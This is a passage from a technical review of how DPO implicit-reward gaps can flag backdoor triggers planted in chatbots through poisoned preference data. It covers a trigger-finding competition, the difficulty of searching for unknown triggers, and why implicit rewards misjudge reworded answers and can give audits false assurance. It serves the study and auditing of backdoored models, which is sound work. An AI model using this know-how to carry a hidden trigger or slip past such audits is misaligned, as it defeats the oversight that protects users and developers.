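|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.4% | 39.6% | 4.2% to 75.4% |
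| 2 | 100.0% | 47.2% | 43.0% to 52.4% |
| 3 | 95.4% | 58.5% | 51.8% to 65.2% |
| 4 | 97.6% | 6.1% | 0.4% to 16.8% |
| 5 | 97.0% | 49.6% | 43.6% to 53.4% |

Model 3 was above 50% with all four phrases that were not its own, while Model 4 stayed at or below 17%. Model 1 was at about 75% with two of the phrases that were not its own and about 5% with the other two. Sampling noise can't explain differences this large. All the rates are multiples of 0.2 points, which suggests 500 prompts and a standard error of little more than two points.

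Xie and colleagues take the high rates in Model 3 as a sign that it is susceptible to other phrases too. The competition offers a rough check on this that doesn't involve the gap. Rando and colleagues had trained an explicit reward model on the uncorrupted data, and they used it to score the chatbots' actual answers. Higher scores mean safer answers:

| Model | No phrase | Random phrases | Own trigger |
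|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.78 | −0.50 | −12.09 |
| 2 | 2.56 | 2.38 | −6.12 |
| 3 | 2.00 | 0.59 | −5.62 |
| 4 | 3.33 | 0.80 | −5.11 |
| 5 | 1.88 | 0.93 | −7.44 |

The true triggers clearly work, but the effect of other phrases is less clear. If both papers number the models in the same order, random phrases barely changed Model 2's answers, yet its misspecification rate with other models' triggers was 47%. Random phrases lowered Model 4's score by 2.5 points, the second-largest drop, but its rate was only 6%. Random phrases differ from other models' triggers, so some mismatch is expected, but the comparison does not support reading the rate as a measure of how badly a model behaves.

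### Why the choice of answers favours the result

The trained model wrote both answers itself. The average log-ratio of a model's own answers to a prompt is the KL divergence, which is never negative, so their average implicit reward is zero or higher, whether the answers are good or bad. The average can be negative for answers that the model wrote for a different prompt.

Let $P$ be the trained model's distribution over answers at the plain prompt, and $T$ its distribution when the trigger is present. Let $R$ be the reference model's distribution, and suppose that the trigger doesn't change it. This is roughly plausible, since Llama2-7b never saw the corrupted data. The acceptable answer comes from $P$ and the unacceptable one from $T$, which gives these expected log-ratios:

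| | Acceptable answer | Unacceptable answer |
|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | $\mathrm{KL}(P\Vert R)$ | $\mathrm{KL}(T\Vert R)-\mathrm{KL}(T\Vert P)$ |
| Prompt with trigger | $\mathrm{KL}(P\Vert R)-\mathrm{KL}(P\Vert T)$ | $\mathrm{KL}(T\Vert R)$ |

At the plain prompt the unacceptable answer suffers a deduction, which raises the gap. With the trigger present the acceptable answer suffers one, which lowers it. Subtracting the expected gap in the second row from that in the first leaves

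$$\mathrm{KL}(T\Vert P)+\mathrm{KL}(P\Vert T)$$

This is positive whenever the trigger changes the model's answers at all. The quality of the answers doesn't enter into it.

In an invented example, a hidden phrase switches a chatbot between two equally good answers, A and B. The chatbot gives A 99% of the time without the phrase and B 99% of the time with it, while the reference model gives each 50% of the time. Under the same sampling rule, the "acceptable" answer is nearly always A and the "unacceptable" one nearly always B. With the phrase present, the gap is negative when the acceptable answer is A and the unacceptable one is B, which happens in 0.99 × 0.99, or 98%, of cases. Without the phrase, the gap is negative only when the two are reversed, which happens in 0.01% of cases. The phrase therefore raises the misspecification rate from 0.01% to 98%, even though neither answer is worse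 than the other.

Some of the rise from 20% to 40% with foreign triggers may have a similar cause. Any phrase that changes the model's answers, even to other harmless ones, lowers the expected log-ratio of the original harmless answer.

The result was not guaranteed, though, because the argument concerns averages and the gap can fall without going below zero. For the plain prompts, the harmful answer had the higher implicit reward about a fifth of the time, even though the sampling favoured the harmless one. Length may be part of the reason. In the three examples printed by Xie and colleagues, the refusal is four words long and the harmful answer twelve or thirteen, and every additional token can add to the log-ratio. The competition scores also confirm that the answers with the trigger were worse on average. The gap therefore passed a sanity check, since it would have been of little use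 for finding unknown triggers if it had stayed positive with a known, working one.

The experiment provides even less evidence about the value of the reference model. If the trigger leaves $R$ unchanged, the trained model's log-odds between the two answers shift by the same amount as the gap, so a tester could have seen the shift without any subtraction. The automated prompt search in the same paper provides better evidence for the subtraction. Against one chat model, the search succeeded on 10.6% of test requests within ten attempts, and on none when Xie and colleagues left the reference model out.

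### What a fairer test would hold fixed

The experiment rightly used the same two answers for every phrase, but one of the phrases being compared had produced one of those answers. A fairer test would take both answers from a source unconnected to the suspect model or its trigger, such as human writers or an unrelated chatbot, and use them with every version of the prompt. The gap could then rise or fall when the trigger appears, depending on whether the trigger makes harmful answers in general more likely or only the particular ones the model tends to write.

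Both answers should come from the same kind of source, because taking only one from the reference model would introduce a new bias. Rafailov and colleagues show that the expected log-ratio of answers sampled from the reference model is minus a KL divergence, so it is never positive.

The test also needs clean models, which have no trigger. If a phrase produces a 50% misspecification rate in clean chatbots as well, the same rate in a suspect model means little. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) uses a similar control to search a model's parameters for trigger words. Khilar ranked all tokens by how strongly fine-tuning had affected the way the model processes them. The rankings from two unrelated clean models had a correlation of 0.78, so most of the signal had nothing to do with triggers. Scoring each token against its average over several clean models removed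 much of this shared pattern. A tester could compare misspecification rates with a clean average in the same way. Another useful control would be a model with a harmless trigger that changes only the style of its answers, because a measure of misspecified rewards should not be affected by it.

### Confirming a trigger and finding one

To compute the gap, a tester needs the probabilities that two models give to a chosen text, plus an example of each kind of answer. An interface that returns only the model's replies isn't enough. The reference model doesn't have to be the suspect model's direct ancestor, at least for some purposes. When Xie and colleagues replaced Llama2-7b with TinyLlama, a much smaller pretrained model, their search still succeeded on 10.6% of requests within ten attempts. Its success rate on a single attempt, however, fell from 4.8% to zero.

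The example answers are harder to get. Xie and colleagues got their harmful answers by using the true trigger. A tester who suspects a particular phrase can likewise add it to some requests, collect the answers and compare them with the answers to the plain requests. Reading the answers will usually show whether the phrase is a trigger, so the tester hardly needs the gap. Khilar estimates that an auditor with one correct word of a trigger could try the obvious completions and confirm it "in minutes".

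Without a suspect phrase, a tester has to search for the trigger. The triggers in the competition could be up to 15 tokens long, with about 32,000 possible tokens at each position, which makes more than $10^{67}$ combinations. Rando and colleagues received twelve valid entries. One competitor recovered one trigger exactly and another except for its last character, but five of the twelve entries had total scores on the safe side of zero. The two best entries relied on comparing the five models with one another, which a tester with only one model cannot do.

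Knowing the harmful behaviour helps less than one might expect in finding the prompt that triggers it. The Trojan Detection Challenge, an earlier contest, gave participants the exact outputs and asked for the prompts that produced them. Khilar cites a recall of about 0.16 for one family of methods in that contest, roughly what randomly sampled sentences achieved. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) also distinguishes known from unknown behaviours, describing tests for known ones as "relatively straightforward" and assurance against unknown ones as the more critical challenge.

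A searcher may not need to find the exact trigger phrase. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) tested random parts of a five-token trigger. In a model with 270 million parameters, a single token set off the hidden behaviour about half the time. An eight-billion-parameter model often responded to three or more tokens, while a third model was less sensitive. Their detection method directly uses the change in a model's answers as one of three signals, and it needs no examples of harmful answers. They concede that the observation behind it, that a trigger makes the model write something different, "may seem tautological". Audits that start without a suspected behaviour have to rely on signals of this sort.

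If a tester does have example answers, the gap could be used to rank candidate phrases, but false alarms are likely. Nine of the 20 pairings of a model with another model's trigger had a misspecification rate above 50%. A threshold of 80% would have separated all the true triggers from the false ones, but each model was tested with only four false triggers, and a real search would have to rule out millions.

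## Why the implicit reward misjudges unfamiliar answers

Taking both example answers from a source unconnected to the suspect model removes the bias of the trigger experiment, but these answers may be quite unlike those in the preference data, and the implicit reward may then rank them in the wrong order. The original DPO paper left open how well the implicit reward generalises to such answers. A year later, *RewardBench* (2024), a benchmark for reward models, still called the comparison between DPO models and explicit reward models "unstudied".

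An explicit reward model beat a DPO model's implicit reward on *RMGAP*, but the two models were trained on different preference data. That difference, rather than how they compute the reward, may explain the explicit model's whole lead. A fair comparison requires training both kinds of model on the same preferences.

### The same preferences, two kinds of reward

Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, made the first systematic comparison of this sort. They started from three chat models with two to seven billion parameters (Gemma-2B, Gemma-7B and Mistral-7B) and three preference datasets, and trained an explicit reward model and a DPO model for every combination. They then measured accuracy, the share of pairs in which the preferred answer gets the higher reward. They did this on unseen pairs from the same dataset and on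 five other datasets, which have different prompts, different writers of answers and sometimes different judges. These are the accuracies in per cent, averaged over the three models:

| Training data | Same dataset, implicit | Same dataset, explicit | Other datasets, implicit | Other datasets, explicit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 72.3 | 71.6 | 63.1 | 66.8 |
| Chatbot Arena | 79.0 | 77.7 | 62.0 | 64.0 |
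| UltraFeedback | 78.8 | 80.5 | 65.4 | 67.9 |

On familiar data, the explicit reward was more accurate than the implicit reward in 52% of comparisons, which is effectively a tie. On unfamiliar datasets, it was more accurate in over 90% of comparisons. Lin and colleagues found that the implicit reward was less accurate on these datasets by 3 percentage points on average and by 7 at most.

The win rate makes the difference look bigger than it is, because a lead of one point counts as much as a lead of five. It also seems to count each training run only once, after averaging over the other datasets, because three models, three training sets and three repeats make 27 runs, and 14 out of 27 is 52%. On single datasets the explicit reward wins less reliably. For Gemma-2B, the implicit reward was ahead in 4 of the 15 pairings of a training set with a different test set, though it never led by more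 than 1.3 points and trailed by as much as 5.0.

Both kinds of reward were less accurate on unfamiliar data, and this drop was much larger than the difference between the two. Averaged over all runs, accuracy fell by about 13 points for the implicit reward and about 10 for the explicit one. Even the explicit reward models ranked a third of the unfamiliar pairs wrongly.

Lin and colleagues ran two more tests with Gemma-2B to find out whether new prompts or new answers make the implicit reward less accurate. To test new prompts, they trained on judgements of Reddit summaries and tested on summaries of news articles that the same people had judged. To test new answers, they kept the prompts of UltraFeedback, had two versions of Llama-3-8B write fresh answers, and asked GPT-4 to judge them. The implicit reward was less accurate than the explicit one in both tests. However, the first test changes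 the answers as well as the prompts, because summaries of news articles use different words from summaries of Reddit posts.

The weakness also carries over into training. In iterative DPO, a model writes several answers to each of a new set of prompts, a reward picks the best and the worst, and the model then trains on that pair. Lin and colleagues ran two rounds of this with Gemma-2B, once with each kind of reward, and measured how often GPT-4's own answers lost to those of the resulting model (with a correction for length):

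| Reward that picks the pairs | Before any preference training | After ordinary DPO | After round 1 | After round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit | 5.88% | 10.09% | 13.56% | 13.86% |
| Implicit | 5.88% | 10.09% | 11.02% | 11.13% |

The two rounds added 3.8 points with the explicit reward and 1.0 with the implicit one. A small deficit in accuracy can evidently matter a good deal when training uses the reward repeatedly.

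Lin and colleagues also scored their Gemma-2B models on *RewardBench*, which has a safety category:

| Training data | Safety accuracy, implicit | Safety accuracy, explicit |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 68.2% | 74.1% |
| UltraFeedback | 50.5% | 52.4% |
| Chatbot Arena | 33.3% | 37.7% |

The explicit reward does better each time, but the choice of training data matters far more. HH-RLHF contains judgements on helpfulness and harmlessness, while Chatbot Arena contains ordinary conversations. A model trained on Chatbot Arena ranks safety pairs less accurately than chance with either kind of reward.

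However, *RM-Bench* (2024), a benchmark built around subtle errors and differences of style, found that DPO models scored higher than explicit reward models in a comparison on four preference datasets, with a 13-billion-parameter model as the reference. Both kinds performed poorly, with the explicit models scoring only between 52% and 60%, where guessing gives 50%. Still, the result shows that the explicit reward doesn't do better on every kind of unfamiliar data, and any explanation of the implicit reward's deficit has to account for that.

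### How one training step spreads to other answers

The difference between the two rewards is puzzling because they can start from the same language model and learn from the same pairs with the same loss. *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) traced the difference to the last step of the computation.

A language model first turns the text so far into a long list of numbers, called the hidden representation $h$. Texts with similar meanings tend to get similar representations. A final matrix $U$, with one row $U_v$ for every token $v$ in the vocabulary, then turns the representation into a score for each possible next token, and these scores determine the probabilities. The implicit reward comes from these probabilities. An explicit reward model does away with the matrix and uses a single list of weights $u$, which it applies to the representation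 of the prompt and the whole answer:

$$r(x,y)=\langle u,\,h_{x,y}\rangle$$

The angle brackets stand for the inner product, which is large when two lists of numbers point in similar directions.

Suppose training takes one small step on a pair with prompt $x$, preferred answer $y_w$ and rejected answer $y_l$. What happens to the reward of some other answer $\bar y$ to some other prompt $\bar x$? To keep the algebra manageable, Razin and colleagues assume that the representations stay fixed and only $u$ or $U$ changes. For the explicit reward, the change is

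$$\Delta r(\bar x,\bar y)=\eta\,g\,\langle h_{\bar x,\bar y},\;h_{x,y_w}-h_{x,y_l}\rangle$$

where $\eta$ is the step size and $g$ is the sigmoid weight that the loss gives to the training pair. The words of the answers don't appear anywhere in this formula. If the representation of the new answer resembles that of the preferred answer more than that of the rejected one, its reward goes up, even if it has no word in common with either.

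For the implicit reward, it's easiest to begin with answers of one token. The gap between two tokens depends only on the difference between their scores, because the normalising term of the probabilities cancels. A training step moves this difference only through the rows of $U$ that belong to the two training answers. At a new prompt $\bar x$ with answers $\bar y_w$ and $\bar y_l$, the gap (here with $\beta$ included) therefore changes by

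$$\Delta\,\text{gap}=\eta\,g\,\beta^2\,\langle h_{\bar x},h_x\rangle\;m$$

Each answer in the new pair adds 1 to $m$ if it matches the training token in the same role, and subtracts 1 if it matches the one in the opposite role. So $m$ is 2 if the new pair is identical to the training pair, −2 if it has the same tokens with their roles swapped, and 0 if neither token occurred in training.

This works well with familiar answers. If a model learns to prefer "yes" to "no" at one prompt, its preference for "yes" also grows at every prompt with a similar representation. *On the Generalization of Preference Learning with DPO* (Im and Li, 2024) derives an equation of this form and uses it to prove that, under certain conditions, a DPO model ranks the answers to new prompts correctly with high probability after a limited number of training steps. The conditions concern how many different concepts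 the data cover and how similar the answers are in structure. In the paper's leading example, the prompts ask whether the model would say a given statement, and the answers are always "yes" and "no".

With unfamiliar answers, $m$ is zero for every training pair, so the gap never changes. Razin and colleagues formalise this in a theorem. It assumes that the step size is sufficiently small, the representations stay fixed, every training answer is a single token, and both kinds of reward can rank all training pairs correctly. Both rewards then reach perfect accuracy on the training data. On any pair of tokens that did not occur as training answers, the implicit reward's accuracy is exactly 50% throughout training, counting ties as half right, however good the representations are. The explicit reward eventually ranks correctly at least those pairs that are ranked correctly by the direction that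 separates better from worse training answers by the widest margin. The number of such pairs depends on how well the representations capture meaning.

### Why a paraphrase can lose

Longer answers share at least some words with the training data, so the theorem doesn't apply to them directly. The general formula compares every token of the new answer with every token of the training answers. Each comparison contributes the similarity of the two positions, multiplied by a coefficient $\rho$. For two positions where the model's next-token probabilities are $p$ and $q$, with token $a$ in the new answer at the first and token $b$ in the training answer at the second,

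$$\rho=\mathbf{1}[a=b]-q(a)-p(b)+\sum_v p(v)\,q(v)$$

Contributions from the preferred answer count as a plus and those from the rejected answer as a minus.

In an invented example, the model gives the same probabilities at both positions: 45% for "yes", 45% for "certainly" and 10% for "no". The last term is then 0.415. If the preferred answer and the new answer both have "yes", the coefficient is 1 − 0.45 − 0.45 + 0.415, or about 0.52, and the reward of the new answer goes up. If the new answer has "certainly" instead, the coefficient is about −0.49, and its reward goes down by nearly as much. If it has "no", the coefficient is only about −0.14. Raising the probability of one word at a position lowers the probability of the others, and the most probable alternatives to a word are often its synonyms.

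With one-token answers, these losses cancel in the difference between the rewards of two unseen tokens, so the theorem gives 50% and no lower. In longer answers, the tokens at each position come after different text, so the losses need not cancel, and the paraphrase of a preferred answer can receive a lower reward than the paraphrase of a rejected one.

Razin and colleagues tested this with prompts that ask whether a model agrees with a statement. They wrote four preferred answers expressing agreement and four rejected answers expressing disagreement, trained both kinds of reward on four small language models, and then reworded the answers. This time, training could change all parameters, including those that produce the representations.

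| Answers | Explicit reward, accuracy | Implicit reward, accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original wording, new prompts | 100% | 100% |
| Reworded, training prompts | 100% | 2.2% |
| Reworded, new prompts | 100% | 1.9% |

The first row agrees with Im and Li in that new prompts did no harm while the answers stayed the same. The other two rows are far worse than chance, probably in part because of the particular wording. Half of the rejected training answers begin "My judgement", and both reworded versions of the preferred answers begin "My response". Training had made "My" a less likely opening, which lowered the implicit reward of the reworded answers. This fits the explanation well, but it also means that the 2% shows how badly the implicit reward can misjudge a paraphrase and is weak evidence about the average one.

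### Paraphrases, translations and new subjects

For a more realistic test, Razin and colleagues trained both kinds of reward on six chat models with one to eight billion parameters. The training data were 2,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, a general chat dataset. They had GPT-4.1 paraphrase the test answers or translate them into French and Spanish, and they added two sets of mathematics problems and one of programming tasks. A check by hand found that 39 of 40 paraphrases kept the original meaning. In a second experiment they trained on 1,000 pairs from the mathematics dataset RewardMATH and used the same tests. These are the average accuracies in per cent:

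| Test answers | Chat training, explicit | Chat training, implicit | Maths training, explicit | Maths training, implicit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat, original | 75.2 | 64.6 | 48.7 | 47.5 |
| Chat, paraphrased | 68.7 | 57.9 | 46.7 | 43.3 |
| Chat, in French | 64.5 | 61.6 | 48.4 | 47.5 |
| Chat, in Spanish | 66.2 | 61.2 | 48.5 | 46.2 |
| Maths (RewardMATH) | 59.4 | 59.3 | 97.1 | 97.2 |
| Maths (*RewardBench*) | 51.3 | 73.7 | 98.8 | 51.5 |
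| Code (*RewardBench*) | 75.4 | 83.0 | 60.4 | 74.0 |

After chat training, the explicit reward did better than the implicit one on every version of the chat answers, including in all 18 comparisons on the paraphrases (six models, three runs each). The difference was starkest after maths training. Both rewards were correct about 97% of the time on RewardMATH, but on another collection of mathematics problems the explicit reward was correct about 99% of the time, while the implicit reward did no better than chance.

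Token overlap alone doesn't explain why the implicit reward did better on French translations than on English paraphrases, since a French answer shares even fewer tokens with the training data. The difference may come from the coefficient $\rho$, which is strongly negative only when each word would have been likely in the other's place. That is often true of English synonyms but seldom of a French word in an English sentence. A translation would then mostly lose the benefit of training, while training can actively lower the reward of a paraphrase. Razin and colleagues don't make this argument, and the experiment can't confirm it.

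When the subject changed altogether, the implicit reward did as well as the explicit reward or better. After chat training, it beat the explicit reward by 8 points on code and by 22 on one of the two mathematics sets. After maths training, it was 14 points ahead on code. Lin and colleagues' findings would suggest the opposite, but their tests covered only chat, summaries and question answering.

These results don't establish that implicit rewards transfer well to new subjects. Implicit rewards had no advantage on RewardMATH, which is also mathematics, so the 22-point advantage on the other maths set may partly reflect how that set was constructed. After maths training, both rewards scored slightly below 50% on all chat answers, so doing "comparably" there means that neither had learned anything useful. Each test set also had only 200 pairs. Razin and colleagues leave the cause of the advantage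 to future work.

The two studies also differ on familiar data. Lin and colleagues found no difference on unseen pairs from the training dataset, while Razin and colleagues found one of more than 10 points in the chat experiment. The amount of training data is a likely reason, since Lin and colleagues used about 100,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, some fifty times as many as Razin and colleagues. With more data, fewer test answers contain wording that did not appear in training. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025) supports this explanation. In its experiments with a 774-million-parameter model on safety preferences, learning an explicit reward outperformed DPO as the number of examples fell. It also includes a proof that explicit rewards can need fewer examples, though Razin and colleagues object that the proof relies on an unusual form of reward and an estimation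 method tailored to it.

### Scoring answers without being able to write them

Earlier researchers had suggested a different reason for the deficit. A DPO model can give an answer a higher implicit reward only by becoming more likely to write it. In many tasks, writing a correct answer is much harder than recognising one. A reward that depends on the ability to write correct answers should therefore be less accurate than one that depends only on the ability to recognise them.

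Razin and colleagues prove that this argument fails. They multiply the reference model's probability of every correct answer by $e^{\delta/\beta}$, leave the other answers alone, and rescale so that the probabilities sum to one. In the resulting model, every correct answer has an implicit reward exactly $\delta$ higher than every incorrect one, so the model always ranks correct answers above incorrect ones. Yet the total probability of correct answers grows by a factor of at most $e^{\delta/\beta}$. If the reference model wrote a correct answer once in a trillion attempts and $\delta/\beta$ is 5, the new model writes one at most about once in seven billion attempts.

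The proof shows only that such a model can exist. To test whether ordinary training produces one, Razin and colleagues used the problem of finding Hamiltonian cycles in graphs, which are networks of points joined by lines. A Hamiltonian cycle is a route along the lines that visits every point exactly once and returns to the start. Checking a proposed route is easy, but no fast general method for finding a correct one is known. The researchers generated ten-point graphs that each had at least one such cycle, and paired a correct route with an incorrect one. They then trained both kinds of reward on 1,000 such pairs, starting from a language model with one billion parameters.

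On 200 new pairs of routes, the implicit reward had an accuracy of 0.993, slightly above the explicit reward's 0.980. But when the same model had to write a route for each of the 1,200 graphs, it produced no correct ones. Random guessing would almost certainly have done no better, because a graph with one cycle has only 20 correct orderings of its points out of more than 3.6 million.

This rules out the claim that a model must be able to write good answers for its implicit reward to score them. The difficulty of writing may still matter in some tasks. The result is also consistent with the explanation based on tokens, because all the routes use the same ten numbers and the test contained no unfamiliar words.

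Two other possible causes are the reference model, which only the implicit reward uses, and the representations of unfinished answers, which the explicit reward ignores. Razin and colleagues trained an implicit reward without a reference model and an explicit one that averages over all positions in the answer. Neither change affected the pattern much. But a tester still needs the reference model for a DPO model that was trained with one. *RewardBench* tested ten such models without it, and their accuracy clearly fell; *RM-Bench* also found a large drop. In *RewardBench*, replacing the correct reference model with a similar one reduced one DPO model's accuracy to roughly the level of guessing.

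A third kind of reward helps to narrow down the cause. It is the probability that a language model says "yes" when given the prompt and the answer and asked whether the answer is good. This reward is also a token probability, but the token is "yes" for every answer. In the chat experiment it was right on 66.7% of the paraphrased pairs, close to the explicit reward's 68.7% and well above the implicit reward's 57.9%. The implicit reward's lower accuracy therefore comes from using the probabilities of the answer's own words.

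Even that may be partly a matter of training. Gao and colleagues, whose log-ratio trained at every point of a solution outdid the DPO reward on mathematics, also tested an explicit reward called Q-RM. On finished solutions in a familiar format, the DPO reward was within a point of it for all four base models. On the task of locating faulty steps, where the format was new, the scores (F1, out of 100) were as follows:

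| Base model | DPO reward | Explicit reward (Q-RM) | Log-ratio trained at every point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 27.8 | 38.2 | 39.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 42.4 | 45.3 | 45.6 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 27.5 | 27.3 | 34.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 31.9 | 37.7 | 38.3 |

In three of the four models, the DPO reward did worse than the explicit one, much as it did in the chat experiments. But a log-ratio trained with a different objective did as well as the explicit reward or better. This suggests that better training can make up for some of the weakness, though it doesn't refute Razin and colleagues, since the task is different and the new format changes more than the choice of words. A tester usually can't benefit from better training, because the developers have already trained the model under test with the method they chose.

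### Gaps that depend on wording

For the reward gap, the consequence is that its value at a prompt can depend on how the two sample answers are worded. Two refusals with the same meaning may give different gaps, even with different signs. Suppose a model can respond to a dangerous request in only three ways:

| Response | Reference model | Trained model | Log-ratio | Gap to the harmful answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
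| Refusal, wording A | 30% | 94% | 1.14 | 3.44 |
| Refusal, wording B | 30% | 2% | −2.71 | −0.41 |
| Harmful answer | 40% | 4% | −2.30 | |
| Either refusal | 60% | 96% | 0.47 | 2.77 |

Training raised the share of refusals from 60% to 96%, as the developers wanted, but it did so by concentrating probability on wording A, perhaps because all the refusals in the preference data used it. A tester who picked wording B would find a negative gap and report the model as misspecified at this prompt. The log-ratio correctly measures how training changed the probability of wording B, but the tester would be wrong to treat that wording as representative of all refusals.

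The reverse error is also possible. If a harmful answer in the tester's wording became less likely while another version of it became more likely, a tester relying on the gap would wrongly conclude that the model was safe. This error is more serious for an audit because the tester would have no reason to look again.

Some choices of sample answers should reduce the problem. Computing the gap with several wordings of each answer shows how much it depends on wording, and a change of sign between wordings suggests that the gap is unreliable. A refusal in the model's usual style is better than an unusual one. Using the same two answers across many prompts is better still, because Im and Li's result and the first row of the rewording experiment both suggest that the implicit reward works well on new prompts when the answers are familiar. Refusals are easier to reuse because they tend to follow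 a formula, while harmful answers have to fit the request. The implicit reward is therefore probably less reliable for the unacceptable answer than for the refusal.

The size of these errors in an adversarial prompt search is unknown. Both Lin and colleagues and Razin and colleagues reported average accuracies over prompts from ordinary datasets, not prompts chosen by an adversary. An adversarial search selects the prompts with the lowest gaps, whatever made them low. Suppose that training failed on 50 of 10,000 prompts, and that unlucky wording produced a negative gap on 2% of the rest. A tester who collected every prompt with a negative gap would have about 250, and four out of five would be false alarms.

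## What finite preference data leave undetermined

The original DPO paper reported a slight fall in quality late in one experiment and raised over-optimisation as a possible cause. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested three training losses and found over-optimisation with all of them. Their explanation, that preference data leave most of the implicit reward undetermined, is directly relevant to the reward gap.

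### Over-optimisation with an explicit reward model

To measure over-optimisation, researchers need a measure of quality that the optimisation does not use. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a six-billion-parameter reward model in place of human judges. They labelled 100,000 pairs of answers with it, trained smaller reward models on those labels, and then optimised language models against the smaller ones. As optimisation continued, the smaller reward model's score kept rising, while the large one's score rose at first and then fell.

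They optimised in two ways: by reinforcement learning, and by best-of-$n$ sampling, which draws $n$ answers and keeps the one with the highest score. Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised model and the original one. The quality $R$, measured from its starting level, then followed two simple formulas:

$$R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(a-b\log d),\qquad R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d\,(a-b\,d)$$

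The constants $a$ and $b$ differ between the formulas and depend on the reward model. The reinforcement learning curve peaks where $\log d=a/b-1$ and returns to its starting level where $\log d=a/b$. At that point $d$ is $e$ times as large as at the peak, so the KL divergence is about 7.4 times as large. For best-of-$n$, the KL divergence is four times as large. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula using data up to $n=1{,}000$, then confirmed in an experiment that it extrapolates to $n=60{,}000$.

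### The same curve without a reward model

Rafailov and colleagues trained Pythia models, a family of open language models, with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on 92,000 pairs of summaries of Reddit posts. They used seven values of $\beta$ and three losses, each of which applies a different function to the implicit reward gap $z$ of a training pair:

| Loss | Function of the gap | As the gap grows |
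|---|---|---|
| DPO | $-\log\sigma(z)$ | keeps falling, ever more slowly |
| Identity preference optimisation (IPO) | $(z-1)^2$ | falls until $z=1$, then rises |
| Sequence likelihood calibration (SLiC) | $\max(0,\,1-z)$ | falls until $z=1$, then stays at zero |

GPT-4 compared each model's summaries with human-written ones on 256 held-out posts. With a sample this small, each win rate has a standard error of about three percentage points, so the pattern across runs matters more than any single result.

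Quality rose and then fell as a smaller $\beta$ let the models move further from the reference model. With the weakest penalties, most of the 6.9-billion-parameter runs peaked after a quarter of the data, or about 23,000 pairs. Their quality then declined while the KL divergence kept growing. Every run passed through the data only once, so training repeatedly on the same pairs can't have caused the decline.

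The smallest model moved furthest from its reference model, and its performance began to decline almost at once. IPO was less prone to over-optimisation and showed little or none with the largest model. This may be because its loss narrows the gap within a pair when the gap exceeds 1. SLiC's loss also stops widening the gap at 1 but doesn't narrow a larger one, and SLiC did about as badly as DPO.

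The reinforcement learning formula from 2022 fitted these win rates with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. A quadratic in $d$, the form of the best-of-$n$ formula, fitted about as well as the 2022 formula, so the data support a hump-shaped curve but don't determine its equation. DPO and SLiC produced similar curves with a different model, the two-billion-parameter Gemma 2, on conversations about helpfulness and harmlessness.

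### Accuracy on pairs and quality of answers

Developers often judge a reward by its accuracy on held-out pairs. Rafailov and colleagues compared this accuracy with the win rate across their runs. They found little or no correlation for DPO and SLiC. IPO showed a weak positive correlation, but only because larger models had both higher accuracy and higher win rates; it disappeared among models of the same size. Training loss predicted the win rate no better than accuracy did.

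Accuracy depends on how the model ranks two supplied answers, whereas quality depends on which answers it writes itself. *Preference learning made easy* (2025) draws the same distinction between the DPO loss, which measures how well the implicit reward predicts people's choices, and the win rate, which is the share of comparisons that the model's own answers win. In simulated settings, some models had both a lower DPO loss and a lower win rate than others.

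Chen and colleagues found that the accuracy of the trained model's own ranking, without the reference model subtracted, rose with the win rate while the model was still close to its reference model. Later in training, when the model was further away, accuracy and win rate moved in opposite directions. If the accuracy of the implicit reward behaves similarly, a plot that mixes early and late checkpoints could show no relation between accuracy and win rate.

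In an audit, a high share of positive gaps on a fixed set of answer pairs is therefore poor evidence that a model behaves well, and a poor basis for choosing between two versions of a model. But Rafailov and colleagues compared different models over the same prompts, while a tester who searches for failures compares different prompts within one model. We can't judge from their result how well the gap guides that search.

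### What a comparison pins down

The log-ratios for every possible answer to every possible prompt form one long list, $v$. Each comparison concerns the difference between two entries of $v$, so we can write it as a row with +1 at the preferred answer, −1 at the rejected one and zeros everywhere else. These rows form a matrix $Q$. The loss depends on $v$ only through $Qv$, so adding any $u$ with $Qu=0$ to $v$ leaves the loss unchanged. The set of all such $u$ is the null space of $Q$.

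If the data compared every pair of answers to a prompt, the only change in the null space would be an equal shift in all of that prompt's log-ratios, and even that would be excluded because probabilities must sum to one. Real data contain far fewer comparisons. In the summarisation experiment, $Q$ has 92,000 rows, while the number of columns grows exponentially with the length of the answers. The log-ratios of answers that nobody compared can therefore change freely relative to the rest, as long as the probabilities at each prompt still sum to one.

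Rafailov and colleagues illustrate this with one prompt and three possible answers. Two people compare $y_1$ with $y_2$ and disagree, and nobody looks at $y_3$. The contradictory labels fit best when $y_1$ and $y_2$ have the same log-ratio, whatever that log-ratio is. If the reference model gives each answer a third, all of these trained models fit equally well:

| Probabilities of $y_1$, $y_2$, $y_3$ | Gap between $y_1$ and $y_2$ | Loss per comparison | Gap between $y_1$ and $y_3$ |
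|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45, 0.45, 0.10 | 0 | 0.69 | +1.5 |
| 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0 | 0.69 | 0 |
| 0.01, 0.01, 0.98 | 0 | 0.69 | −4.6 |

The range runs from (0.5, 0.5, 0) to (0, 0, 1). The second endpoint is a limit, because the log-ratios of $y_1$ and $y_2$ are undefined once their probabilities reach zero. The loss stays at 0.69 as the policy approaches this limit. The contradiction between the labels gives the loss a minimum at a finite gap between $y_1$ and $y_2$, but it doesn't cause this freedom. With one consistent label, the loss would keep falling as the gap grew, and the probability of $y_3$ would be just as free.

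Suppose $y_1$ is a refusal and $y_3$ is a harmful answer that never appeared in the data. The gap a tester measures between them could be +1.5 or −4.6, and both values are equally consistent with the preferences.

### Does training end up in the bad solutions?

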